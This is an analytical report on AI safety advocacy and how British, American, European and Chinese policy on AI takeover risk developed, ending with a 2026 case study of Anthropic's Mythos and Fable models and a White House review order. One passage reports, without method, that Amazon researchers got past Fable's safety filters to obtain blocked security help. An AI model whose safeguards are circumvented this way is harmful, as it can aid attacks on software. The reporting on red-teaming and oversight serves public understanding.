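The center closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Its supporters blamed funders for preferring research and expecting too much of advocacy groups, but also admitted that it had hired too quickly and that disagreements over direction had led two founding staff members to leave. Former staff conceded that they didn't really know how much impact the center had. Its closure is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to fund a group like this than of whether its briefings worked.

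### Should advocates talk about extinction?

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later signed it. The early advisers were wrong, which matters for other campaigners who avoid the word for fear of ridicule. But ControlAI never tested a milder statement, which might have attracted more signatures or led to a law.

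Miotti and colleagues argue that a milder message would fail even if more people accepted it. Banning superintelligence would mean giving up economic and military advantages, so they think that unless governments understand that survival is at stake, they will settle for half measures. They also accuse AI companies of softening their public warnings, the opposite of the usual charge that labs exaggerate. In more than 300 meetings, they found that most lawmakers had never had anyone explain the risk of extinction to them.

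Gabriel Alfour, one of the three, made a similar case for frankness in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. One reader replied that it was still unclear whether campaigners achieved more by demanding an immediate moratorium or by building support for AISI and better tests. The reader was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning about deepfakes, so the doubt was about what to ask for, and advocates can ask for modest measures while being honest about extinction.

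ControlAI itself has done roughly that. NC12 never uses the word "extinction". It refers to infrastructure, national security and harm to human life. Superintelligence appears only near the end, in the list of topics for the government's reports. The group seems to have used frank language to recruit supporters and security language to draft a law they could defend in the Commons.

A harder objection is that lack of awareness may not be the main obstacle. Miotti and colleagues expect little opposition once people understand the danger, because almost nobody wants to die. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, a version of their plan on the Alignment Forum, objected that this treats a conflict of interests as a misunderstanding. The heads of the leading labs signed the 2023 statement and kept building more capable models. They understood the warning but had reasons to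 continue, as do governments that want growth or military power, and briefings alone can't remove those reasons.

The 10% in the title is also weak evidence for the plan. Miotti and colleagues estimate a 10% chance of a ban with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. A reader of the LessWrong version pointed to a footnote saying that these probabilities came mostly from "gut feeling".

### Advocacy or research?

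Mass_Driver estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thinks the main problem is AI companies' bad incentives, which researchers already understand well enough and advocates have to change. García Martínez wouldn't focus on the ratio, but agrees that advocacy needs more money and people. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who don't have time to look for technical papers.

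Some funders worry that poor advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that is hard to repeal. Advocates answer that AI is becoming a political issue anyway, and that companies will lobby whether or not anyone opposes them. Both points seem right, and they are a better argument for funding careful advocates than for waiting.

The British record suggests that lawmakers need more people to explain the risk to them, since so many had never heard of it. But it also shows why advocates need research. The parliamentarian who asked what he could do needed a workable proposal, and the definition in NC12 appears to have left out the unreleased models that worry ControlAI most. A few months of legal and technical work on that definition might have helped more than another 20 signatures.

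## Case reports, 2023 to 2025: London, Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement in 2025 endorsed a warning that their government had taken up two years earlier. In about seven months of 2023, Britain went from treating AI catastrophe as a remote possibility to hosting an international summit on it. This section uses Britain and three other governments to test the common claim that a government's view of takeover risk follows the views of its domestic labs.

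### London

Two open letters drew attention to the subject that spring. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. ControlAI now opens its briefings with that statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, but not the March letter. The May statement did not commit them to any action.

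| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 22 | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| March 29 | A British white paper calls existential risks "high impact, low probability" |
| April 13 | The investor Ian Hogarth warns of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times |
| April 24 | The government announces a £100 million AI taskforce |
| May 24 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of the three labs |
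| May 30 | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
| June 7 | Britain announces a summit on AI safety |
| June 18 | The government names Hogarth chair of the taskforce |
| November 1–2 | The summit meets at Bletchley Park, and Sunak launches AISI |

Sunak discussed existential risk with AI company CEOs six days before the extinction statement came out, so its publication cannot be what first alarmed him. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), issued on the day of the meeting, lists "existential threats" among the risks discussed. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself, and that he asked why they had signed the statement, which mentions pandemics and nuclear war. But the statement was not yet public. Sunak may have seen an early copy, though it seems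 more likely that TIME's two sources combined separate memories.

The taskforce was already a month old when the lab heads arrived, so they didn't start the process either. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI firms, had helped design it, according to TIME. One of its original aims was to build Britain's own AI capability, and the emphasis on safety grew after Hogarth took over. Both men are hard to classify as industry insiders or outsiders. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and had also told governments to slow the labs down.

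Only the labs could supply access to their models. Sunak got all three to promise it before anyone had settled what it meant. When officials then asked for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the labs refused, and the government dropped the request. TIME reports that officials privately called the request a mistake and thought it more important to keep the labs friendly. The two sides settled on tests run through the companies' own computers, with a promise that the labs would not log them.

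Safety advocates had access too. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, presented a paper on regulating frontier models to Sunak's advisers that summer. Staff of DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had helped write it, so the advocates' advice was partly the companies' advice too. Critics complained that people linked to effective altruism, a charitable movement that often prioritises preventing AI catastrophe, had crowded out those worried about bias and privacy. In the same months, the government disbanded the advisory board of an older data ethics body, The Record reported.

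Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who belongs to the movement, said such groups had petitioned the government for years and doubted they had become any better at it. He thought the world had changed instead. Most likely, ChatGPT made ministers receptive, a few well-connected advisers turned their interest into a safety program, and the lab heads made fear of AI respectable. The extinction statement gave Sunak something to cite. "The very pioneers of AI are warning us," he told a conference in June.

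At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* lists the practical results as an agreement on testing, a permanent AI Safety Institute, an international advisory panel and a scientific report. Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that Sunak gave little detail about the testing agreement.

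The scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio may have mattered more. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. It gave officials in many countries a summary that no company had written, though much of the evidence on the newest models still came from the labs. It reported that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, with some considering the danger implausible and others likely. An official who read it would have learned that the risk was a serious but unresolved scientific question.

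#### From safety to security and growth

Sunak lost the election of July 2024. The new Labour government didn't introduce the binding rules the party had promised. In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the statement from the next big summit, in Paris, and then renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes this as a turn away from safety to match new American priorities.

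That reading is right about the politics but too strong about the testing. AISI had examined 16 models by early 2025 and later ran the hacking tests that confirmed Anthropic's and OpenAI's claims. But the plan to legislate faded. Labour wanted investment, and TIME pointed out that a country with little power over American companies had reason not to antagonize them. Donald Trump's return to office made a British law on American labs even riskier.

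None of this required ministers to change their minds about AI takeover. In late 2025, Sunak told a Bloomberg columnist that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because the labs were cooperating with testers (Olson 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*). By late 2026 the government was giving AISI more money and seeking legal powers to inspect AI companies, but it had not passed the binding rules that Labour had promised.

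### Washington

The American government first relied on promises from AI companies. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that they would test models before release, let outsiders take part in the testing and share information about risks. The promises had no legal force. On October 30 President Biden signed an executive order that made part of them compulsory. Any company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government and report its safety test results. Probably no model then on sale had used that many.

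The labs clearly shaped the July promises, since they negotiated them. More groups had a hand in the executive order. Jason Matheny, head of RAND and a former Biden official, told his staff that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the next week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* went further, saying RAND had heavily shaped the order. Matheny's remark is decent evidence that officials listened to RAND. But leaders like to tell their staff that the work mattered, and "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to writing a memo that an official read.

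#### The placed fellows

RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found that Open Philanthropy was also funding more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical training in government for a year or two. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

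Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI.

Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, said the network's focus on extinction would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, and that licensing would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

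Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals, didn't select applicants for their views on AI risk and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said rules on frontier models would burden the rich labs most and so help smaller firms. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy.

The reply on money is fairly convincing, because a donor who gives away the gains has little to earn from a license. The reply on selection is weaker. A 2022 program document said it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity. A funder with no hope of profit can still influence a legislature by deciding which kind of expert it gets for free.

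Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were also helping pay for AI staff in Congress, through a nonprofit, the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) names the offices that took the association's six fellows, and two of them, Heinrich's and Rounds's, also had Horizon fellows. A senator with an adviser from each source may be better informed than one with neither.

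Both programs filled a gap that Congress created in the 1990s when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* puts the office's final budget at $22 million a year and reports that company briefings now fill much of the gap.

The fellows' effect on law is hard to find. Blumenthal's licensing plan never passed, and neither did a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. After Alstott and others testified in September 2023, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which suggests the testimony deepened a fear he already had.

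#### The counter-campaign and the reversal

IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, which were not represented in the extinction statement, responded by arguing that strict rules would hand America's lead to China and crush open-source developers. Axios (2024) reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator were stepping up their visits to lawmakers in May 2024. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counted 2,136 people who lobbied on AI in 2023. Many described their work as educating lawmakers. "They want to be educated," one trade group's top lobbyist said of Congress in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*.

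Some lawmakers did become more hesitant to regulate AI. Representative Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by AI in 2023, but a year later he wanted somebody to name the specific threat before he would legislate. Representative Jay Obernolte, after months of talks with IBM and its allies, called licensing the wrong path and said his colleagues had become more realistic. Lieu's request was fair, and advocates in 2024 had mostly forecasts to offer him. The lobbying may have worked because this was a real weakness in their case.

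The labs' positions were changing as well. The AI Now Institute notes that within fifteen months Sam Altman went from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision. So by the time Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, few large companies still defended it. He had promised the repeal during the campaign. In June his administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

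Anthropic and the donor-funded groups kept warning about AI risk, and David Sacks attacked them both. Open Philanthropy told Fortune (2025) that leaders across the political spectrum shared its concern about unprecedented risks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a third public letter, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but this time the heads of the leading labs didn't sign. No government adopted the ban. The missing signatures may have hurt its chances, though a ban is also a much bigger request than treating AI risk as a priority.

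By late 2026 the Trump administration had returned to voluntary testing and had a safety accord with six companies, but still required no license.

### Brussels

The European Union fits least well with the idea that governments adopt the views of their own AI labs. Its AI Act was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament then pressed for duties on developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted, partly to protect young European developers such as the French company Mistral, and proposed codes of conduct instead. A 36-hour negotiation in December ended in a compromise that imposed binding duties on developers of the most powerful models and left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

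EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code, taking comments from more than 1,000 interested parties. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Safety-minded researchers therefore drafted the text that everyone else had to argue about, a role that none of the fellows in Washington had.

The companies had better access to the drafters than most other participants. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, found that the model developers got their own workshops with the chairs. About 350 other organizations submitted questions through an app, voted on them and couldn't unmute themselves. Google still complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, who were in fact outnumbered.

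The investigation also compared lobby papers with successive drafts. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" be moved from the list of risks companies must assess to an optional list, and the third draft made that change. Demands for checks on copyrighted training data were weakened to "reasonable efforts".

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code. The drafters could have had their own reasons for the changes. But the changes closely match what the companies wanted, and the companies had leverage because a voluntary code has no effect if nobody signs it.

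The American government's mission to the EU also pressed the Commission with a letter opposing the code, according to *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025). In July the heads of 46 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a delay. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) argued against the delay. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so safety advocates were lobbying in Brussels too, with far less money. Five American technology companies spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying that year, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

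Despite all this, loss of control stayed in the code. The second draft listed loss of human oversight among the risks that companies must address, and the final code of July 2025 named loss of control as one of four, along with weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. One participant said companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Companies seem to have fought hardest against rules that threatened their data or increased their legal liability. They may have thought a duty to assess takeover risk would be a small burden, or they may have agreed with it.

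OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the EU's AI code of practice, and Meta refused. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that the rules would stay controversial while other countries moved away from hard regulation. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the duties underlying the code.

### Beijing

China publishes no lobbying reports and few records of who meets its leaders, so researchers have to infer influence from speeches, party documents, job titles and interviews. Translation makes this harder because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a call for AI *anquan* may be about runaway systems, hacking or political content.

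In China, scientists were the first to raise the risk of losing control of AI. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, traces the idea to a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, then the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. The paper warned that a self-improving AI would be catastrophic without countermeasures. In September 2021, a science ministry expert committee led by the policy scholar Xue Lan wrote that AI must always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping launched a global initiative in October 2023 that used nearly the same phrase.

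Xi's wording resembles a phrase the committee used two years earlier. That doesn't prove he took the idea from the committee, but China's institutions make it plausible. Sheehan writes that academics fill government advisory bodies in China, while company executives are less eager and less able to shape policy debates than their American counterparts. China's leading AI companies had also published relatively little safety research.

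Foreign scientists helped draw attention to AI risk in China. Several prominent Chinese academics signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, wrote a paper on extreme risks with Bengio and Hinton. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and concluded that the statement and the Bletchley summit made AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China. Yao, Xue and the former diplomat Fu Ying were then central to a Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes, launched in Paris in February 2025.

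That body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, mostly represents China abroad and doesn't test models itself. Singer and colleagues suspect the party backed it largely to secure a place in international talks. The leadership's first priority was growth, and it does listen to company founders on that subject. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chief executive met both the premier and Xi.

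Still, experts kept their access to China's top leaders. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July that self-improving AI could escape control. It is not publicly known whether he gave the Politburo the same warning. Concordia, a Beijing organization that promotes AI safety, has an interest in finding official concern, but it also reports signs that such concern is limited. Its *AI Safety in China #24* noted that experts, not political leaders, still led discussion of frontier risks at a conference with close ties to China's internet regulator.

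Chinese ministries and standards bodies wrote some of this concern into their documents. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing attention to loss of control in a new standards roadmap. The committee behind China's AI safety framework gathers views from industry as well as researchers, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception and loss of control to its model tests (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #26*).

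MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that Xi publicly called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called this his first known mention of the risk specific to AI, but she wasn't sure he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, attributed the new tone to Chinese models nearing the frontier, because a country that wants to lead has to address what foreigners fear. By that autumn China's AI regulator had also raised the risk, and the Chinese and US governments were discussing AI.

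### Do governments follow their own labs?

If AI companies shaped what governments believe about AI risk, officials would worry in countries where domestic labs worry, and would change their minds after the labs did. The table compares the public positions of officials and labs.

| Case | Domestic labs | Government | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | DeepMind's head signed the extinction statement | Named existential threats and founded AISI | Yes, but other sources came first |
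| Britain, 2025 | No comparable public retreat from the warning | Turned to security and growth | No |
| United States, 2023 | Lab heads warned of extinction | Won promises, then required reports | Yes |
| United States, 2025 | Split, with OpenAI seeking lighter rules and Anthropic still warning | Revoked the order | Partly |
| European Union, 2023–2025 | Mistral resisted strict rules | Made companies assess loss of control | No |
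| China, 2021–2025 | Said little | Gradually adopted scientists' language | No |

The claim does not hold in general. It fits Washington in 2023 best, but even there the labs, the donor-funded experts and independent scientists all said similar things, so it is impossible to isolate the labs' contribution. Britain is a difficult case for a different reason, because DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and two of the three executives who met Sunak ran American companies.

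The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that companies influenced what governments required more than what they feared. British officials gave up on getting access to model weights, and European drafters softened the duties on discrimination and copyright. But Britain and the EU both continued to name loss of control as a risk.

The four governments also differ in ways that could explain their positions without the labs' influence. China draws its advisers from universities, while American executives speak to politicians directly. The European Union had already half written a law when alarm about AI spread, so it could address its concerns there. Britain and the United States changed governments between 2023 and 2025, and Britain and the EU both faced American pressure in 2025. A country whose companies trail the leaders may also find a distant danger easier to ignore, which is how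 Lu explains China's earlier calm.

The four cases are also not independent. Bengio advised the British taskforce, led the international report and helped write the European code. Chinese scientists signed the same statement as the American lab heads, and the Bletchley summit gave them a model to copy. Because so few people carried the argument between capitals, the four governments' shared language is weaker evidence than it would be if each had arrived at it separately.

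## Case report, April to July 2026: Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and the White House

The Trump administration's return to AI testing began with one model. In March 2026 the White House was asking Congress for fewer AI rules. By the end of June it had ordered a voluntary review of unreleased models and used export controls to force one company's newest models off the market. Many details come from officials and company staff who spoke to reporters anonymously. But outsiders can check parts of the story against Trump's order, a leaked earlier draft of it, and Anthropic's public statements.

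| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 20 | The White House asks Congress not to create an AI regulator |
| About March 31 | Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent question technology chiefs about AI and cyberattacks |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, and Bessent warns bank chiefs about it |
| April 13 | AISI publishes its tests of Mythos |
| April 17 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meets Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles |
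| May 21 | Trump cancels the signing of an order with a 90-day review |
| June 2 | Trump signs an order with a review of up to 30 days |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public version of Mythos |
| June 11 | Amazon warns officials about Fable's safeguards |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |

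### Who told the White House about Mythos

The White House's March *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development and create no new federal rulemaking body for AI. It also recommended that national security agencies learn to understand the most advanced models, partly by consulting the companies that build them. So the White House already expected to learn about new dangers from these companies.

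Anthropic was an awkward source for the White House. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the two sides were in court when Anthropic announced Mythos.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company offered the model to selected organizations, including Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, for defensive work. It also mentioned "ongoing discussions" with American officials about what the model could do.

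Those discussions seem to have alarmed officials before the public knew about Mythos. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent held a call with Amodei and other chief executives a week before the announcement. The Wall Street Journal also described a call, which it dated to April. According to its article, reposted in SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Vance was alarmed, partly by a White House briefing, and feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments couldn't handle.

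These may be two accounts of the same call, although only the Journal lists Elon Musk as a participant and only CNBC lists the heads of two security companies. Both rely on unnamed sources, and neither shows who briefed Vance or what he heard.

### Why the administration changed course

Anthropic's private disclosures are the best-supported explanation. Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several of the largest American banks on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The two officials therefore almost certainly knew about Mythos beforehand. The public announcement probably added pressure, but it came too late to explain why they called the meeting.

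AISI published its confirmation later still, six days after the bank meeting. It had tested Mythos before release and may have privately told American officials what it found, but no public record shows that it did. Its report more plausibly helped keep the alarm going by making Anthropic's claims about hacking harder to dismiss as marketing.

David Sacks, Anthropic's best-known critic in Trump's circle, said on his podcast that the hacking risk was "more on the real side", according to an Associated Press story of April 17 carried by Newsmax. This is good evidence that he believed it, since he had accused the company of fearmongering for months and had no obvious reason to help it. But he had left his post as AI adviser in late March, and he spoke after the administration had started to act. He also gave his own reason, that a model that gets better at writing code will get better at finding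 bugs in it, and didn't cite AISI in the remarks quoted.

Banks' exposure to hacking gave Bessent, the treasury secretary, a reason to take charge, though the bankers didn't bring the problem to Washington. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that he and Powell summoned them to make sure they knew about it. Banks were already worried about hacking, which JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in May had been their biggest risk for years (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Wiles, who rarely dealt with AI policy, was receptive to Bessent's concerns about the financial sector and helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. That detail also comes from unnamed sources, though the White House confirmed the April 17 meeting.

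Public opinion is the weakest explanation for the administration's actions in April. Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that polls showed most Americans, including most Republicans, feared what AI would do to jobs, schools and children, but the administration's first steps concerned hacking and banks. Public opinion may have mattered more in late May, when the White House had to decide whether to revive the order Trump had refused to sign.

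Most likely, Anthropic told officials about a new capability, Bessent saw a danger to the banks he was responsible for, and outside testers made it hard for the government to return to its earlier view. In this case a lab changed what a government believed, and the new belief was largely correct.

Anthropic also had something to gain, because a lab in a legal fight with the government benefits from owning something the government needs. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) quotes one official complaining, "They're using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government." Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reports that by the end of April the White House was working on guidance that would let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's ruling against the company. This incentive is a reason to check Anthropic's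 claims, as AISI did, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic invented them.

### How a few phone calls changed the order

Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order. The Commerce Department wanted its testing center to keep leading the evaluation of models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned system to the approval of new drugs. Wiles answered on social media that the president wasn't in the business of picking winners and losers.

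The draft was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Labs could ask the government whether a new model counted as a "covered frontier model", and could let officials examine it for up to 90 days. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) that the leaked text expressly ruled out a mandatory license.

The White House invited technology executives to watch Trump sign the AI executive order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on their way. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning. Musk, who runs xAI, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also spoken to him in the previous day or so, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China.

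Earlier that week, Sacks had reportedly indicated he wouldn't oppose the order. Politico's sources said he later told Trump that voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, and that a future president could easily make it mandatory. Semafor reported that the opponents also worked through sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on Vance's staff.

Trump signed a revised version 12 days later. A leaked draft shows what changed during the delay. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) compares the texts and finds them nearly identical, except that the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. The ban on licensing, which some coverage presented as a feature of the weaker order, was already in the May draft.

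CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes Sacks calling the shorter period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. He also said the White House had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in hacking ability.

The calls are better evidence of influence than Nvidia's lobbying on chip exports, because Trump's earlier intention is known. He had planned to sign a specific text and had invited guests to watch. He changed course within hours of the calls, and the new text met one of the callers' main objections. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so the callers may have pushed him in a direction he already favored. Still, he would probably have signed the 90-day version if nobody had called.

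The companies were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported the voluntary system, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who also build advanced models, opposed it. Musk, Zuckerberg and an investor who sided with them had better access to the president, and this time they prevailed.

### No sign of safety advocates in the drafting

Most of the people known to have discussed the order with officials before the signing were from companies. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the startup Reflection AI, among others. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the order's approach. That post is dated June 30, so the work would have begun around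 April 21, a few days after Amodei met Wiles and Bessent.

Advocates appear in the record mainly as observers. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned order a promising step. He also co-leads a political group that has received money from Anthropic, so he isn't fully independent of the company. Days before the canceled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking for mandatory testing and approval of powerful models.

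In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute published on May 22, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block dangerous ones. The poll came a day too late to affect the signing. It may have helped revive the order, but the text Trump signed moved away from what the letter's signatories and most of the voters polled wanted.

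The advocates' approval may even have hurt the order's chances. An unnamed source told Axios that the canceled order was "just something doomers wanted". Lennett attributes this remark to Sacks, but Axios did not. The remark suggests that some people around Trump saw safety advocates' support for a measure as a reason to oppose it.

Outsiders may have influenced the order indirectly. Frazier and Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, had earlier proposed a similar testing period, though Frazier doesn't claim that officials copied it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, described the order as a rehash of Biden's 2023 order and of several bills in Congress. RAND had said its analyses informed Biden's order. The advocates' earlier work might therefore have influenced parts of the new order even though they had no part in writing it, but nobody has traced the wording far enough to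 show this.

### Fable and Amazon's warning

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, the day Trump signed, said that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5. It ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a new, restricted version of Mythos, but had extra filters to block dangerous requests. The company said these were the strongest safeguards it had ever used, but an official who had read both announcements could reasonably have wondered what had changed since June 2.

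Anthropic had told the government about the release beforehand. It says American officials, AISI and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had got around some of those safeguards. They could make Fable do security work that the filters should have blocked, mainly finding flaws in software. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it doesn't name, called officials that night and the next morning.

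The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official said the government spent hours early on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down but didn't include any details of the threat. Sacks wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic says it considered the problem too small to justify a recall.

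A government letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

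#### Was the flaw serious?

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method worked only for a limited kind of request and didn't unlock the hacking skills that made Mythos dangerous. After two weeks of review, the company added that many weaker models could find the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including a small one that had been on sale for months.

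Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, agreed that the response seemed out of proportion to Amazon's findings. Anthropic had given her the report, but she was judging a specific document in her own field. The government hasn't published its own assessment. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

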